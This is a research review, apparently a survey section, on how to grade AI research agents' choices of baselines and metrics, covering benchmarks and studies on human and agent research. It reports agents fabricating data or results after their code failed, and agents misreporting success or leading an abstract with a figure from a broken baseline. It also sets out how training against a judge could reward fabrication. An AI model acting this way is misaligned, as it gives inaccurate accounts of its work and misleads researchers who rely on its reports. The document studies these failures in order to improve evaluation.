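Luo and colleagues tested only two systems, both using models now well out of date. The closest thing to a repetition is *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026), which tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in situations that tempt an agent to misbehave. Three of its 11 categories follow the earlier work: easy benchmarks, use of test data and selective metrics. Each model faced three scenarios per category, for a total of 21 runs in each category. Human annotators found one failure in the benchmark category and none in the other two.

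The same models did badly when a data file contained column headings but no data. All seven made up data instead of stopping, though some disclosed it. Yang and colleagues infer that models have learned the explicit rules of data science but not when to give up. This seems plausible, but 21 runs per category is a small sample. Even if the models picked flattering metrics 10% of the time, there would be an 11% chance of seeing none in 21 runs. The benchmark also has too few scenarios to show whether newer agents still favour the first items on a list.

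Using a model as a judge, Fei and colleagues found metrics that didn't fit the research goal in 68.1% of 800 runs, a much less favourable result. The problem was among the ten most common for every agent they tested. The two results are compatible, because an agent can report its metrics honestly and still choose unsuitable ones.

The 68.1% may be too high, however. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5 studied small British firms' use of digital technology and measured how much adoption differed by firm size. The judge counted this as the wrong metric because the published study had measured prediction error. But the agent had received only the background and the open question, not that study's goal. A grader who treats the original paper's metric as the correct answer may penalise a reasonable alternative.

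Luo and colleagues also did not test the choice of baseline, since they supplied the scores to beat. That choice can go badly wrong, as in one run that Fei and colleagues describe. An agent forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems reported that a simple model had 22.4% less error than the baseline, a neural network. The network explained only 7.6% of the variation in the data, although the agent noted that more than 60% is typical. In its review of the work, the agent wrote that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and that the main finding was therefore uninterpretable. It did not retrain the network, and it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

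## Written rules for judging a baseline or a metric in human research

Human researchers also choose weak baselines, and some researchers have written rules for recognising them. If such rules work, an evaluator could let agents choose their own baselines and metrics and still grade those choices consistently. Researchers tested how far this is possible in two works from 2024, one on baselines in computational physics and the other on metrics in medical imaging.

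### Two rules for a fair comparison

Partial differential equations describe processes such as the flow of air and water. Computers usually solve them approximately, by dividing space into a grid and time into short steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to give answers faster than these standard solvers. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) checked whether the claimed speed-ups came from fair comparisons.

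Their equal-accuracy rule requires researchers to compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A common mistake is to time the network against the highly accurate solver that produced its training data. The network is less accurate than that solver, which would also run faster at lower accuracy. In two dimensions, halving the number of grid cells in each direction leaves a quarter of the cells and typically allows time steps twice as long, so the solver does about an eighth of the work.

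One rule requires the baseline to be an efficient method for solving the given equation, because the best solver for a problem can be hundreds of times faster than a poor one.

McGreivy and Hakim tried to find every article, up to April 2023, that applied machine learning to a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard solver's. They searched the publication lists of 258 researchers and the articles citing two key papers, shortlisted 358 articles and kept 82. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver. Sixty of the 76 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 passed. Those 14 tended to report smaller gains.

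Twenty-five of the 60 used an inefficient solver, and the other 35 broke only the equal-accuracy rule. A script could often check that rule by rerunning the baseline on coarser grids, which is encouraging for automatic grading. But the review covers one narrow area of science, and McGreivy and Hakim don't claim that the same share holds elsewhere.

### A thousandfold speed-up that became sevenfold

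The most cited of the 76 articles introduced the Fourier neural operator, a network that its creators described as up to 1,000 times as fast as traditional solvers. In one comparison, the network took 0.005 seconds and a standard solver on a 256 × 256 grid took 2.2 seconds, making the network 440 times as fast. McGreivy and Hakim used a different standard method on a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, which stores eight numbers per cell, or 392 in total, compared with 65,536 points on the original grid. The network was only 7 times as fast as this method at equal accuracy. This figure also depends on the hardware, since the network ran on a graphics processor and the solver on a laptop's ordinary processor.

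They reran ten articles in this way, and the standard solver won in seven. The table shows four of the ten.

| Machine-learning method | Published speed | Speed against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | Up to 1,000 times as fast | 7 times as fast |
| DeepONet | 24 times as fast | A tenth as fast |
| Physics-informed DeepONet | Up to 1,000 times as fast | A tenth as fast |
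| Machine-learning-accelerated fluid dynamics | 40 to 80 times as fast | Slightly slower |

They mostly chose highly cited articles on fairly simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. In the last case in the table, the original researchers later tried a stronger baseline and reached a similar conclusion.

A weak baseline can also make a network look worth training when it isn't. McGreivy and Hakim give an equation for the number of simulations, N, after which the network has saved as much time as its training took. Rearranged, it is

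N = (C_data + C_train) / (t_B − t_B / s)

Here C_data and C_train are the times needed to generate the data and train the network, t_B is the baseline's time per simulation and s is the speed-up. Suppose generating the data and training the network take 10 hours in total, or 36,000 seconds. With the published times for the Fourier neural operator, N is 36,000 / (2.2 − 0.005), or about 16,400 simulations. If the baseline takes only 7 times as long as the network, or 0.035 seconds, N rises to 36,000 / (0.035 − 0.005), or 1.2 million.

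Researchers also seem to choose to report metrics that make their methods look good. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 articles with 60 about physics-informed neural networks, which are well known to be slower than standard solvers on these problems. Speed or the amount of computation relative to a standard solver appeared in 80% of the abstracts of the 76 articles, but in only 8% of those about physics-informed neural networks.

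### Where the rules needed judgment

The efficient-solver rule was harder to apply. Three articles failed because their abstracts used a weaker baseline than their results sections or appendices, a discrepancy anyone could find by reading carefully. For six others, McGreivy and Hakim repeated the experiment with a better solver. They write that even people who have developed solvers for years find it hard to predict which will be fastest on a given equation.

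In one article on real-time computer graphics, the researchers rejected a usually better solver because they considered it slower for their purpose. McGreivy and Hakim found this plausible but could not confirm it, so they passed the article. A grader with a list of approved solvers might have failed it.

McGreivy and Hakim also emailed every article's authors, and changed six of the 76 entries in response to the replies. They received fifteen replies, covering 23 articles. Seven agreed with the assessments and six disagreed. Since even two specialists who had written the rules needed corrections from the people they were assessing, an evaluator who grades agents by such rules should probably let the agents reply too. That would take far less work than writing to human authors.

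McGreivy and Hakim want researchers to explain how they chose their baseline and why it is efficient, and to say so if they are unsure. They would reject an article for an unfair comparison, but not for failing to beat the baseline. They also recommend something close to fixed scoring, in which specialists would set challenge problems with a clear metric and either a standard baseline or none, so that nobody could choose a weak baseline.

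### From a medical image to a metric

Metrics present a different difficulty because there are so many. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, report 97 metrics from about 15 years of biomedical image competitions. They also asked the organisers of 138 competitions from 2018 to 2022 why they had chosen their metrics. In 24% of the competitions, the organisers said they chose them because others used them. More than half gave no reason, according to Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025), in *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*. Three competitions based their rankings on two metrics that were the same quantity under different names.

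*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) is a guide to choosing among these metrics. A consortium of 73 experts agreed on it through a Delphi process, answering repeated rounds of questionnaires until they reached a consensus. A researcher using the guide answers set questions about what users need, the size and shape of the targets, the data and the form of the algorithm's output. These answers, which the guide calls a problem fingerprint, lead through a decision tree to suitable metrics. The algorithm's design should not influence the choice, so training a network to reduce some quantity is no reason to score it by that quantity. This rule would count against the AI Scientist v2 for reporting its training loss.

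As in the opening hospital example, an algorithm can have high accuracy and still fail to find a rare target. In the guide's example, an algorithm misses the only positive case among 10,002 cases and raises one false alarm, yet its accuracy is 99.98%.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that the algorithm gets right, would be about 0.50 here, no better than guessing. But it can mislead too. Suppose 100 of 100,100 scans show a disease, and an algorithm finds 99 of them but also raises 99 false alarms. Its balanced accuracy is above 0.99, although half its alarms are wrong and its F1 score is 0.66. The guide therefore also includes the question of whether it matters how often a positive result is correct.

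The table follows a simplified path through the guide for an algorithm that looks for small, rare lesions in brain scans.

| Question | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Must the algorithm find each lesion or outline it exactly? | Find each lesion | Treat the problem as object detection |
| Can anyone count the places with no lesion? | No | Accuracy and specificity don't apply |
| When does a prediction count as a hit? | When its position is roughly right | Use the distance between centres |
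| Is there a required recall? | No | Use the F-beta score |
| Does the algorithm give confidence scores? | Yes | Add a metric that covers many alarm thresholds, such as average precision |

The answer to the first question can determine whether an algorithm scores well or badly. Suppose a scan shows one lesion of 1,000 pixels and nine of 10 pixels each. An algorithm outlines the large one perfectly and misses the rest. Its recall is 92% when counting pixels (1,000 of 1,090) but 10% when counting lesions (one of ten).

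The F-beta score extends F1 to cases where a miss and a false alarm are not equally bad:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

If β is above 1, recall counts more than precision. In the hospital example, Method B found 40 of 50 tumours and raised 60 false alarms. Suppose Method C finds 30 tumours and raises 10 false alarms.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
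| Method B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Method C | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Method C wins if β is 1, and Method B wins if β is 2. A researcher can use the guide to arrive at this family of metrics, but someone who knows how harmful a missed tumour is has to choose β.

### What a marking key could settle

Both sets of rules contain checks that a program could make and others that require an expert.

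| Check | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Both methods have equal accuracy or running time | Rerunning the baseline with different settings |
| The abstract and results use the same baseline | Comparing two passages |
| The metric suits this type of problem | A decision tree and a correct description of the problem |
| Two metrics are not the same quantity | A list of synonyms |
| The baseline is efficient | Knowledge of the field, and often new experiments |
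| The metric weighs errors sensibly | Knowledge of what the errors cost users |

An evaluator could partly automate the check for efficiency by giving a second agent a fixed budget to find a stronger baseline. McGreivy and Hakim did a similar search by hand for their ten reruns. If the second agent finds a stronger baseline, the first agent loses marks. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence that the original baseline was strong, because the second agent might have searched badly.

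No comparable experiment exists for metrics. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct answers against which to test their recommendations, so they relied on consensus, public feedback and trial applications. In the final vote, median agreement on the guide's components was 93%. Public feedback had already led them to add a metric called expected cost, which assigns a penalty to each type of error. The guide now recommends it when some errors are worse than others and the penalties are known. An agent that chose expected cost before this change might have lost marks for a choice the experts later endorsed.

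The guide doesn't cover some problems. When an image contains densely packed objects with complex shapes, it may be impossible to match each predicted object with a real one, in which case the standard metrics fail. The guide allows specialised metrics but doesn't specify which to use. It also doesn't cover tasks such as predicting a continuous quantity. In 2025, Reinke and colleagues reported that they were extending it to image reconstruction, image synthesis and surgery. They had also released an online version, and the guide now has shortcuts for 21 common uses.

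The original guide took two and a half years to produce and covers one type of problem in one field. An evaluator whose tasks range across science can't expect to find a similar guide for each task. But where one exists, an agent that ignores it without giving a reason should lose marks.

### Rules for grading agents

*Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) makes the most explicit proposal for scoring these choices in agents. It compares an agent's experimental plan with a reference plan and grades the structure separately from the particular datasets, baselines and metrics. If the reference uses one dataset of indoor 3D scenes and the agent proposes another, the agent loses marks only for the dataset, not for structure. Different spellings of the same name count as a match.

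This makes grading more consistent, and the separate scores show where a plan differs from the reference. But like the judge that Fei and colleagues used, this method can penalise a reasonable alternative. If the reference plans came from the 76 articles on differential equations, an agent could lose marks on as many as 60 of them for proposing a fairer comparison.

Recommendations based on past papers have a similar weakness. *AgentExpt* (2025) describes a system that suggests baselines and datasets using data from 108,825 papers at ten leading AI venues. The paper notes that a baseline suitable in one setting can mislead in another. A grader could use such a system to find well-known baselines that an agent overlooked. But frequent use doesn't make a baseline strong. Assuming it does would repeat the mistake of the many competition organisers who chose metrics because others used them.

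In *ReasFlow* (2026), a model scores the "design soundness" of an agent's experiments from 1 to 10 without a reference plan, partly on whether the baselines are appropriate and the metrics clear. A plan with one missing baseline can still get 7 or 8. Unlike the equal-accuracy rule, the score descriptions don't explain how to recognise an unfair comparison.

Another approach is to test whether the agent's chosen measure works. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) assesses how well agents choose and develop ways of measuring performance on a limited experiment budget. It also cites an earlier test, BenchBench, that grades benchmark designers on whether their benchmarks are valid, distinguish between systems and rank them reliably. A grader can check the last two by experiment, without assuming that one metric is correct. Judging validity still requires deciding what the benchmark should measure.

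*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests using the checklists that conferences use to make human research reproducible as a template for what agents should submit. It also describes an agent that, given only written instructions, reported success on all eight of its tasks, although none of the results passed verification. The agent's reports matched the verified results only when the software required verification. A checklist that the agent fills in itself would probably be just as unreliable.

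As in Luo and colleagues' test, a grader needs more than the manuscript. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), the *ResearchArena* system produced 117 papers. These could look competitive to reviewers who saw only the text, but none met the standard of a leading conference after a manual audit and reviews that included the code and results.

Where no general rules exist, scientists can write rules for a single project, as they did for Lee and colleagues. Of the 135 submissions, 120 failed at least one requirement about the method or protocol, and 83 missed a scientific target. An evaluator who checked only the targets would have overlooked many of the method and protocol failures.

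Even with clear rules, someone has to decide how many an agent must satisfy. When Lee and colleagues required agents to pass every integrity item, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on six of 15 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. When they lowered the pass mark to 90% of the items, each succeeded on nine.

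## Grading the choice by rubric or expert opinion: MLR-Bench and TASTE

Most research topics have no equivalent of the guide to medical-image metrics. If agents choose freely on these topics, the evaluator has to rely on a judge's general opinion of the work, and the grades mean little unless different judges would give similar ones. Two projects tested how closely judges agree, one with model judges and the other with human experts.

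### A rubric for 201 open tasks

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contains 201 tasks taken from workshops at three leading machine-learning conferences. Each task is a workshop's description of its subject, such as trust in language models, with a list of suggested topics. The agent has to find a research question within that subject and choose the method, data, baselines and metrics itself.

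The work has four stages: an idea of up to 200 words, a proposal of about 2,000 words, the experiments and the paper. Chen and colleagues graded each stage separately, and also graded papers that agents produced from start to finish. They used all 201 tasks for ideas and proposals, but only ten for experiments and papers.

Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acted as judges. Each scored the work from 1 to 10 on criteria such as clarity, novelty and soundness, and the final score is the average of the two. These questions in the rubrics come closest to the choice of baselines and metrics:

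| Stage | Criterion | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Completeness | "Are all necessary experiments, baselines, and ablation studies included in this experimental document?" |
| Experiments | Novelty | "Is the experimental design innovative or derivative?" |
| Whole paper | Soundness | "Are there any major flaws or weaknesses in the experimental design, results or analysis?" |

(An ablation study removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes.)

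None of the rubrics mentions the choice of metric, although the agent is told to include evaluation metrics in its proposal. Baselines are graded only at the experiment stage, where the score depends on whether any are missing, not on how strong they are. An agent that compared its method with the carelessly tuned 60% baseline in the opening example could still get full marks for completeness. A judge might deduct points under soundness, but the rubric doesn't explain how to recognise a weak baseline.

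### High marks for plans, low marks for papers

The judges gave almost every plan a high score. The six models that Chen and colleagues tested averaged between 7.7 and 8.1 for their ideas and between 7.5 and 8.2 for their proposals, even though one model was far smaller than the others. As a judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an overall score of exactly 8 to every proposal by OpenAI's o4-mini and to every one of its own. Such grades are consistent, but they can't be used to tell a good proposal from a bad one.

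Finished papers scored much lower than the plans, so grading only the plans would have made these agents look far better. Three models averaged between 3.8 and 4.7 overall, with about 7.6 for clarity but only about 3.7 for soundness.

The scores were low mainly because the coding agent, Claude Code, fabricated results. In eight of the ten tasks, it reported results from synthetic or placeholder data instead of real experiments, typically after its code had failed to run and even though its instructions prohibited fake data. Human reviewers noticed some cases from implausible numbers, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5. The model judges found more because they also inspected the code and logs, which fits Luo and colleagues' findings on auditing with logs.

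These were agents from early 2025, but the problem has not gone away, as the many failed integrity checks in *Into the Unknown* show.

### Do the judges agree with people, or with each other?

Chen and colleagues recruited ten people who had reviewed for major conferences and assigned two to each paper, with the same rubric and the paper's code. They then compared the gaps between the model judge's scores and the human scores with the gaps between the two humans' scores. They found no statistically significant difference on any of the five criteria, and concluded that the judge agrees with human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agree with each other.

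This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A test can miss a difference because there are too few papers, and a judge's scores can be close to the reviewers' without good judgment. For example, if two people review four papers, a lazy judge who gives every paper a 4 could still be close to both reviewers' scores.

| Paper | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Lazy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 4 |
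| C | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 4 |

The reviewers differ from each other by 1.75 points on average, but the lazy judge differs from them by only about 1.4. By this measure, a judge that has read nothing agrees with the reviewers better than they agree with each other. The real judges were not this bad, since they did vary their scores for finished papers. But a better test would check whether the judges rank the papers in the same order as the human reviewers.

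The two model judges did not even agree on which of two systems was better. Chen and colleagues compared the AI Scientist v2 with their own agent on the ten tasks, and got these overall scores:

| Judge | AI Scientist v2 | Chen and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Average | 4.25 | 3.95 |

The averages suggest a near tie, but each judge strongly preferred a different system. Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the system whose experiments Claude Code had carried out using the same model. It may have favoured its own work, although ten papers per system are too few to be sure. Either way, if only one of these judges had been used, the choice of judge would have decided the winner, much as the choice of metric could change ResearchGym's results.

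### TASTE: which proposal would an expert prefer?

If model judges are unreliable, an evaluator can use human experts as the standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an Anthropic Fellows Program project unrelated to TasteVal, did this for AI safety proposals. It tested whether models could tell which of two proposals an experienced researcher would prefer, without anyone carrying out the proposals.

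Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research problems. The proposals include choices about what to compare. For example, one proposal about AI models that try to get around a monitoring system would compare how often attacks succeed when the attacker knows only the system's specification, when it has also seen records of its own earlier interactions with the system, and when it knows the system's exact settings. But Baig and colleagues told the researchers not to penalise a proposal for its choice of model or dataset, because such choices are easy to change later. The benchmark also gives each proposal one overall score, so it can't isolate the choice of a baseline or metric.

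Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it from 1 to 5 and recorded whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four more to discuss it.

To test the quality of these opinions, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, the held-out researchers. Agreement between partners would have meant little, since they had just talked each other round. For two proposals on the same problem, the held-out researchers agreed this often:

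| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement, so overall the researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and strong confidence alone helped a little. Agreement rose from 53% to 68% only for judgments made after discussion and with strong confidence. Of the 353 comparisons after discussion, just 65, less than a fifth, met both conditions.

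Recordings of the discussions help explain why the researchers disagreed so much. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix such problems. But in 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

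### Why 68% became 77%

The finished benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and held-out researchers agree with an estimated 77% of its labels. This is higher than the 68% figure, which includes pairs scored only one point apart, mainly because Baig and colleagues also removed close calls. They kept a pair only if one researcher had strong confidence about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Requiring a two-point gap raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals on the same problem, though this is based on fewer than 20 comparisons. For proposals on different problems, agreement rose from 64% to 79%.

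The two figures also come from different calculations. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the proposals address different problems, and often no held-out researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one held-out score at random for each proposal and checked which was higher. Suppose proposal A is labelled the better one, and the held-out scores are 4 and 2 for A and 3 and 1 for B. A scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons (4 against 3, 4 against 1 and 2 against 1), so the estimated agreement with the label is 75%. This method adds some noise, because one researcher may be stricter than another. For the 50 pairs where a held-out researcher had scored both proposals, comparing scores from the same researcher gives 83% agreement.

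Ten researchers took part, but one supplied 38 of the 92 labels, another supplied 27, and four supplied none. For 16 pairs, most of the held-out comparisons went against the label, so a model that agreed with the majority would lose marks.

The best model, Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and most of the others did about as well as guessing. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so even Fable 5's lead over guessing is narrow. It matched 69% of the 74 pairs from different problems, which implies that it matched only about four of the 18 pairs on the same problem. One likely reason is that models favoured the proposal that answered the stated problem most directly. Both the researchers and the models had instructions to ignore this, but the models didn't follow them well. When Baig and colleagues hid the problem, the models' accuracy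 on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

The 77% comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model answered alone, so the comparison doesn't show that models judge proposals worse than a researcher working alone. More reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% to 60%, so discussion might help it too.

Baig and colleagues suggest that future raters should judge only proposals in their own narrow area. Researchers who have written a paper on the same question as the proposal would be an extreme case of such specialists.

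### Right answers from rules and from outcomes

*Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids disagreement over the right answers by using rules, rather than opinion, to generate both the cases and the answers. Its benchmark, RD-Bench, has 2,000 cases, each describing the state of an imaginary research project. The model has to decide, for example, whether the evidence is sufficient, or whether to continue, modify or abandon the current direction.

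Labels set by rules are perfectly consistent, but they may not match what a good researcher would choose. In a check on an earlier version, a model that hadn't seen the labels matched only 15 of 60 (25%), where guessing would match 23%. Either the model chose poorly or the rules produced poor labels, and we can't tell which without expert answers.

The main results have the same ambiguity. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 36.4% of the answers right, where guessing would get about 30%. A tiny model that Zeng and colleagues trained on cases from the same rules got 89.4%. That model could learn the rules without learning anything about research, and Zeng and colleagues say the benchmark measures agreement with explicit rules. Their longer list of research decisions includes whether an experiment is valid, which is close to asking whether a baseline is fair, but the benchmark doesn't yet cover that decision.

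Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, instead judge choices by how they turned out. They searched thousands of records of agents working on software and machine-learning tasks for moments when an agent could have taken either of two directions. In some cases, two attempts at the same task took different directions, and one succeeded while the other failed. In others, a single agent abandoned one direction and later succeeded with another. The model under test sees the work up to that point and has to pick the direction that turned out better. The benchmark, Taste-Bench, has 502 such questions, 112 of them from machine-learning research.

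As in *Tampered ML*, a model has to choose correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, which is much further above guessing than Fable 5's 60% on TASTE. On TASTE, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 48%, slightly below guessing. So predicting which approach will work may be quite a different ability from predicting which proposal a safety researcher will like.

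Outcomes are less subjective than opinions, but luck affects them. Suppose one direction succeeds in 60% of attempts and another in 40%, and one agent tries each. The probability that only the better direction succeeds is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the probability that only the worse one succeeds is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. When only one succeeds, the label would therefore mark the worse direction as better about 31% of the time (0.16 / 0.52).

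Pan and colleagues tried to remove such cases. They had several models read the full record and dropped any question where a model disagreed with the label. Of the 4,657 candidate questions, 10.8% passed this and the other filters. Two people then reviewed a sample, and 170 of their 172 clear judgments matched the labels. Because they judged after seeing what had happened, their review confirms the labels but doesn't show that an expert would have made the same choice in advance.

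Models often could not make that choice either. Their average accuracy was 62.3% when the decisive evidence was already visible, but 21.0% when it appeared only after substantial further work. Pan and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helped two of the models, and it didn't.

More importantly for the choice of metrics, someone has to define what counts as a better outcome. Pan and colleagues used the tests and scores that came with each task, so the metric was again fixed in advance. In the Amazon project, this method would have labelled the larger codebook the better decision because it raised the coherence score. Like TasteVal, Taste-Bench tests how well a model pursues a given target, not whether it would choose a good one.

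### Leaving the question to the agent

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) argues for giving agents this freedom anyway, on the grounds that formulating questions that matter is where research agents now need the most work, and that the way to study this is to let them do it. The agent received only a broad area, the use of new technology on societal problems, and chose its own questions, comparisons and measures. It completed all five runs without research advice from people.

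The instructions still had a strong influence. In earlier runs on computer science, the agent often studied topics such as caches and document retrieval. After the author removed that field and suggested societal problems instead, 14 of the agent's 15 candidate questions were about them. Within that area, it kept returning to a few well-documented resources, and four of the five final papers used the same kind of satellite data.

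The quality of its choices is hard to assess, because all the judges were AI models and the author had not calibrated their scores against human decisions. Two models reviewed each finished paper twice:

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 10 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Reviews that judged the paper good enough for a workshop | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Average difference between two reviews of the same paper | 0.4 | 0.6 |

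Each model's grades were fairly consistent across repeated reviews, but the two models' grades differed by 1.3 points on average. An evaluator who repeated the review with only one model would overestimate how reliable the grades are. Both models rated the papers low on novelty, and 19 of the 20 reviews described the main result as partly predictable from the design. A planned human evaluation could show whether either model's standard is reasonable.

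A third model reviewed the first drafts with full access to the records. In one run, the agent had written a rule before the experiment for qualifying its claim if scrambled data worked as well as the real data. The scrambled data did about as well, but the agent didn't apply the rule in the draft's abstract. The reviewer flagged this, and the agent withdrew the claim. The reviewer could find the mistake by checking the draft against the agent's own rule, without relying on a general opinion about good research.

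### What the disputed cases contain

Both TASTE and Taste-Bench become more reliable by leaving out cases. This makes sense for a first benchmark, since grading an answer requires some idea of what is right. But choosing between two metrics is often difficult because experts disagree about which errors matter more. A filter for agreement would remove a case where half of a group of doctors would accept more false alarms to find one more tumour and the other half would not. In most of the remaining cases, one option is clearly worse. An agent could do well on these and still make poor decisions where a laboratory most needs good judgment.

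Experiments could settle some of the disputes between researchers, such as how well a technique will generalise, and the results could be used as labels, but no experiment will settle a disagreement about the relative importance of novelty and feasibility.

For these cases, an evaluator could ask the agent for the probability that an expert would prefer option A, instead of asking it to choose. The evaluator could then pick an expert at random, count their preference as 1 for A and 0 for B, and penalize the agent by the squared difference between that number and its stated probability. If 60% of experts prefer A, the average penalty is 0.24 for an agent that answers 60% and 0.40 for one that is certain of A. The agent therefore does best by reporting how expert opinion is actually divided. But an agent that always answered 50% would average 0.25, which is only slightly worse than 0.24, so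 the evaluator would need many cases and many experts, and TASTE had four raters per proposal. Even with enough of both, the test would measure how well agents predict expert opinion and would not show whether that opinion is right.

### Training agents to please a judge

Chen and colleagues suggest using their judge to train research agents as well as to test them. Flaws in the judge would then matter more, because an agent in training will learn whatever raises its score. Under their rubric for experiments, adding several weak baselines could raise the completeness score more easily than tuning one strong baseline.

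Training could also encourage fabrication. Suppose an honest report of a failed experiment scores 4, while a fabricated success scores 7 if the judge believes it and 2 if the judge detects it. If the judge detects a share d of fabrications, fabricating scores 7 − 5d on average, which is more than 4 when d is below 0.6. Training against a judge that caught half of all fabrications would therefore teach the agent to fabricate. A judge with the code and logs should catch more, but the agent would also learn which fabrications the judge misses.

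Baig and colleagues propose using TASTE more safely, as a separate test of whether another training method has improved a model's judgment. But if developers kept whichever method scored best on TASTE's 92 pairs, they would also be selecting for agreement with the two researchers who supplied 65 of the labels.

It is easier to check that training has worked when outcomes supply the labels. Pan and colleagues trained a model on their software questions, and its accuracy on unseen tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. When they gave its advice to another agent on 41 programming tasks, that agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. The advice was unusually relevant because it concerned decisions that earlier agents had faced on the same tasks. But the programs had to pass tests, so the model could not have produced this gain just by learning to sound convincing.

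Nobody has an equivalent test for the choice of a metric. The nearest substitute is to train with one judge and evaluate with others, including human experts whose grades are never used in training. Gemini and Claude ranked the same two systems in opposite orders, so an improvement that appears only in the training judge's scores should count for very little.

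## rTaste: agents set their own test of success before the experiment runs

An evaluator can rely less on general opinions about good research by letting an agent define success and then holding it to that definition. Kanke tried this with six frontier models in October 2026. Unlike TasteVal, which fixes the metric for every task, rTaste lets the agent choose the question, the measure and the threshold for success. The agent must commit to these before anyone runs the experiment.

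### From a recent paper to an audited result

Kanke chose seven language-processing papers with public code. All were at most about two months old, so there was little follow-up work for an agent to copy. Each agent read one paper, searched the literature and proposed five small experiments. Kanke gave the agents no hypothesis and told them that they did not have to improve the paper's own metric and that an experiment is useful only if its outcome is not obvious in advance.

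For each experiment, the agent wrote a registration with a hypothesis, the closest earlier work, the method and a *registered event*, which occurs if one stated statistic passes a stated threshold. For example, the event might be that a new method's accuracy on a set of questions is at least 5 percentage points higher than an old one's. After committing to all five registrations, the agent estimated the probability of each event and ranked the experiments by how much they were worth pursuing.

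A separate agent, the executor, then wrote and ran the code for every experiment, including those ranked last. It had at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor and could use only open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Kanke deleted the results the executor submitted, reran its code on a new machine, and used the number from this rerun to determine whether the event had occurred.

Finally, three model auditors judged whether the experiment had followed its registration and whether its evidence was valid, and rated its research value from 0 to 3. Kanke calls an experiment *sound* if most auditors found that it met both criteria, *valuable* if its median rating was at least 2, and *new* if neither of two other model judges found close earlier work.

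According to *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, an agent with a long experiment plan may change its success criteria or declare success on incomplete results. rTaste addresses this problem with a separate executor. The agent with a stake in the event occurring never works on the code, and a comparison of two numbers determines whether it occurred. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes another system that freezes a prediction before the experiment that tests it.

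### 415 experiments

Each model worked on each paper twice, once alone and once as a team of two proposers, a critic and a lead. One of the 84 runs produced nothing because the model's provider refused the requests. The other 83 produced 415 experiments.

| | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Proposed | 415 |
| Delivered a result | 412 |
| Sound | 369 |
| Sound, valuable and new | 194 |
| Also non-obvious and beyond the paper | 73 |

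The last row comes from a review that Kanke added after the study, using the same three models as auditors. An experiment counts as non-obvious if at least two auditors judged both that at most two in ten researchers would list the idea among their first ten follow-ups and that the paper hadn't already reported or suggested it. It goes beyond the paper if it builds on the work or opens a new direction instead of checking, repeating or explaining a result.

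About two-thirds of the proposals built on the source paper, 24% checked one of its claims and only 5% opened a new direction. One source paper, on a faster way of generating text, had an appendix with an argument that the method was correct. All eight runs by the four larger models began their lists with the same check of that argument.

However, of the 126 experiments that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper, 73 (58%) were sound, valuable and new, compared with 121 of the other 289 (42%). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of those 126.

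### Strict tests and easy tests

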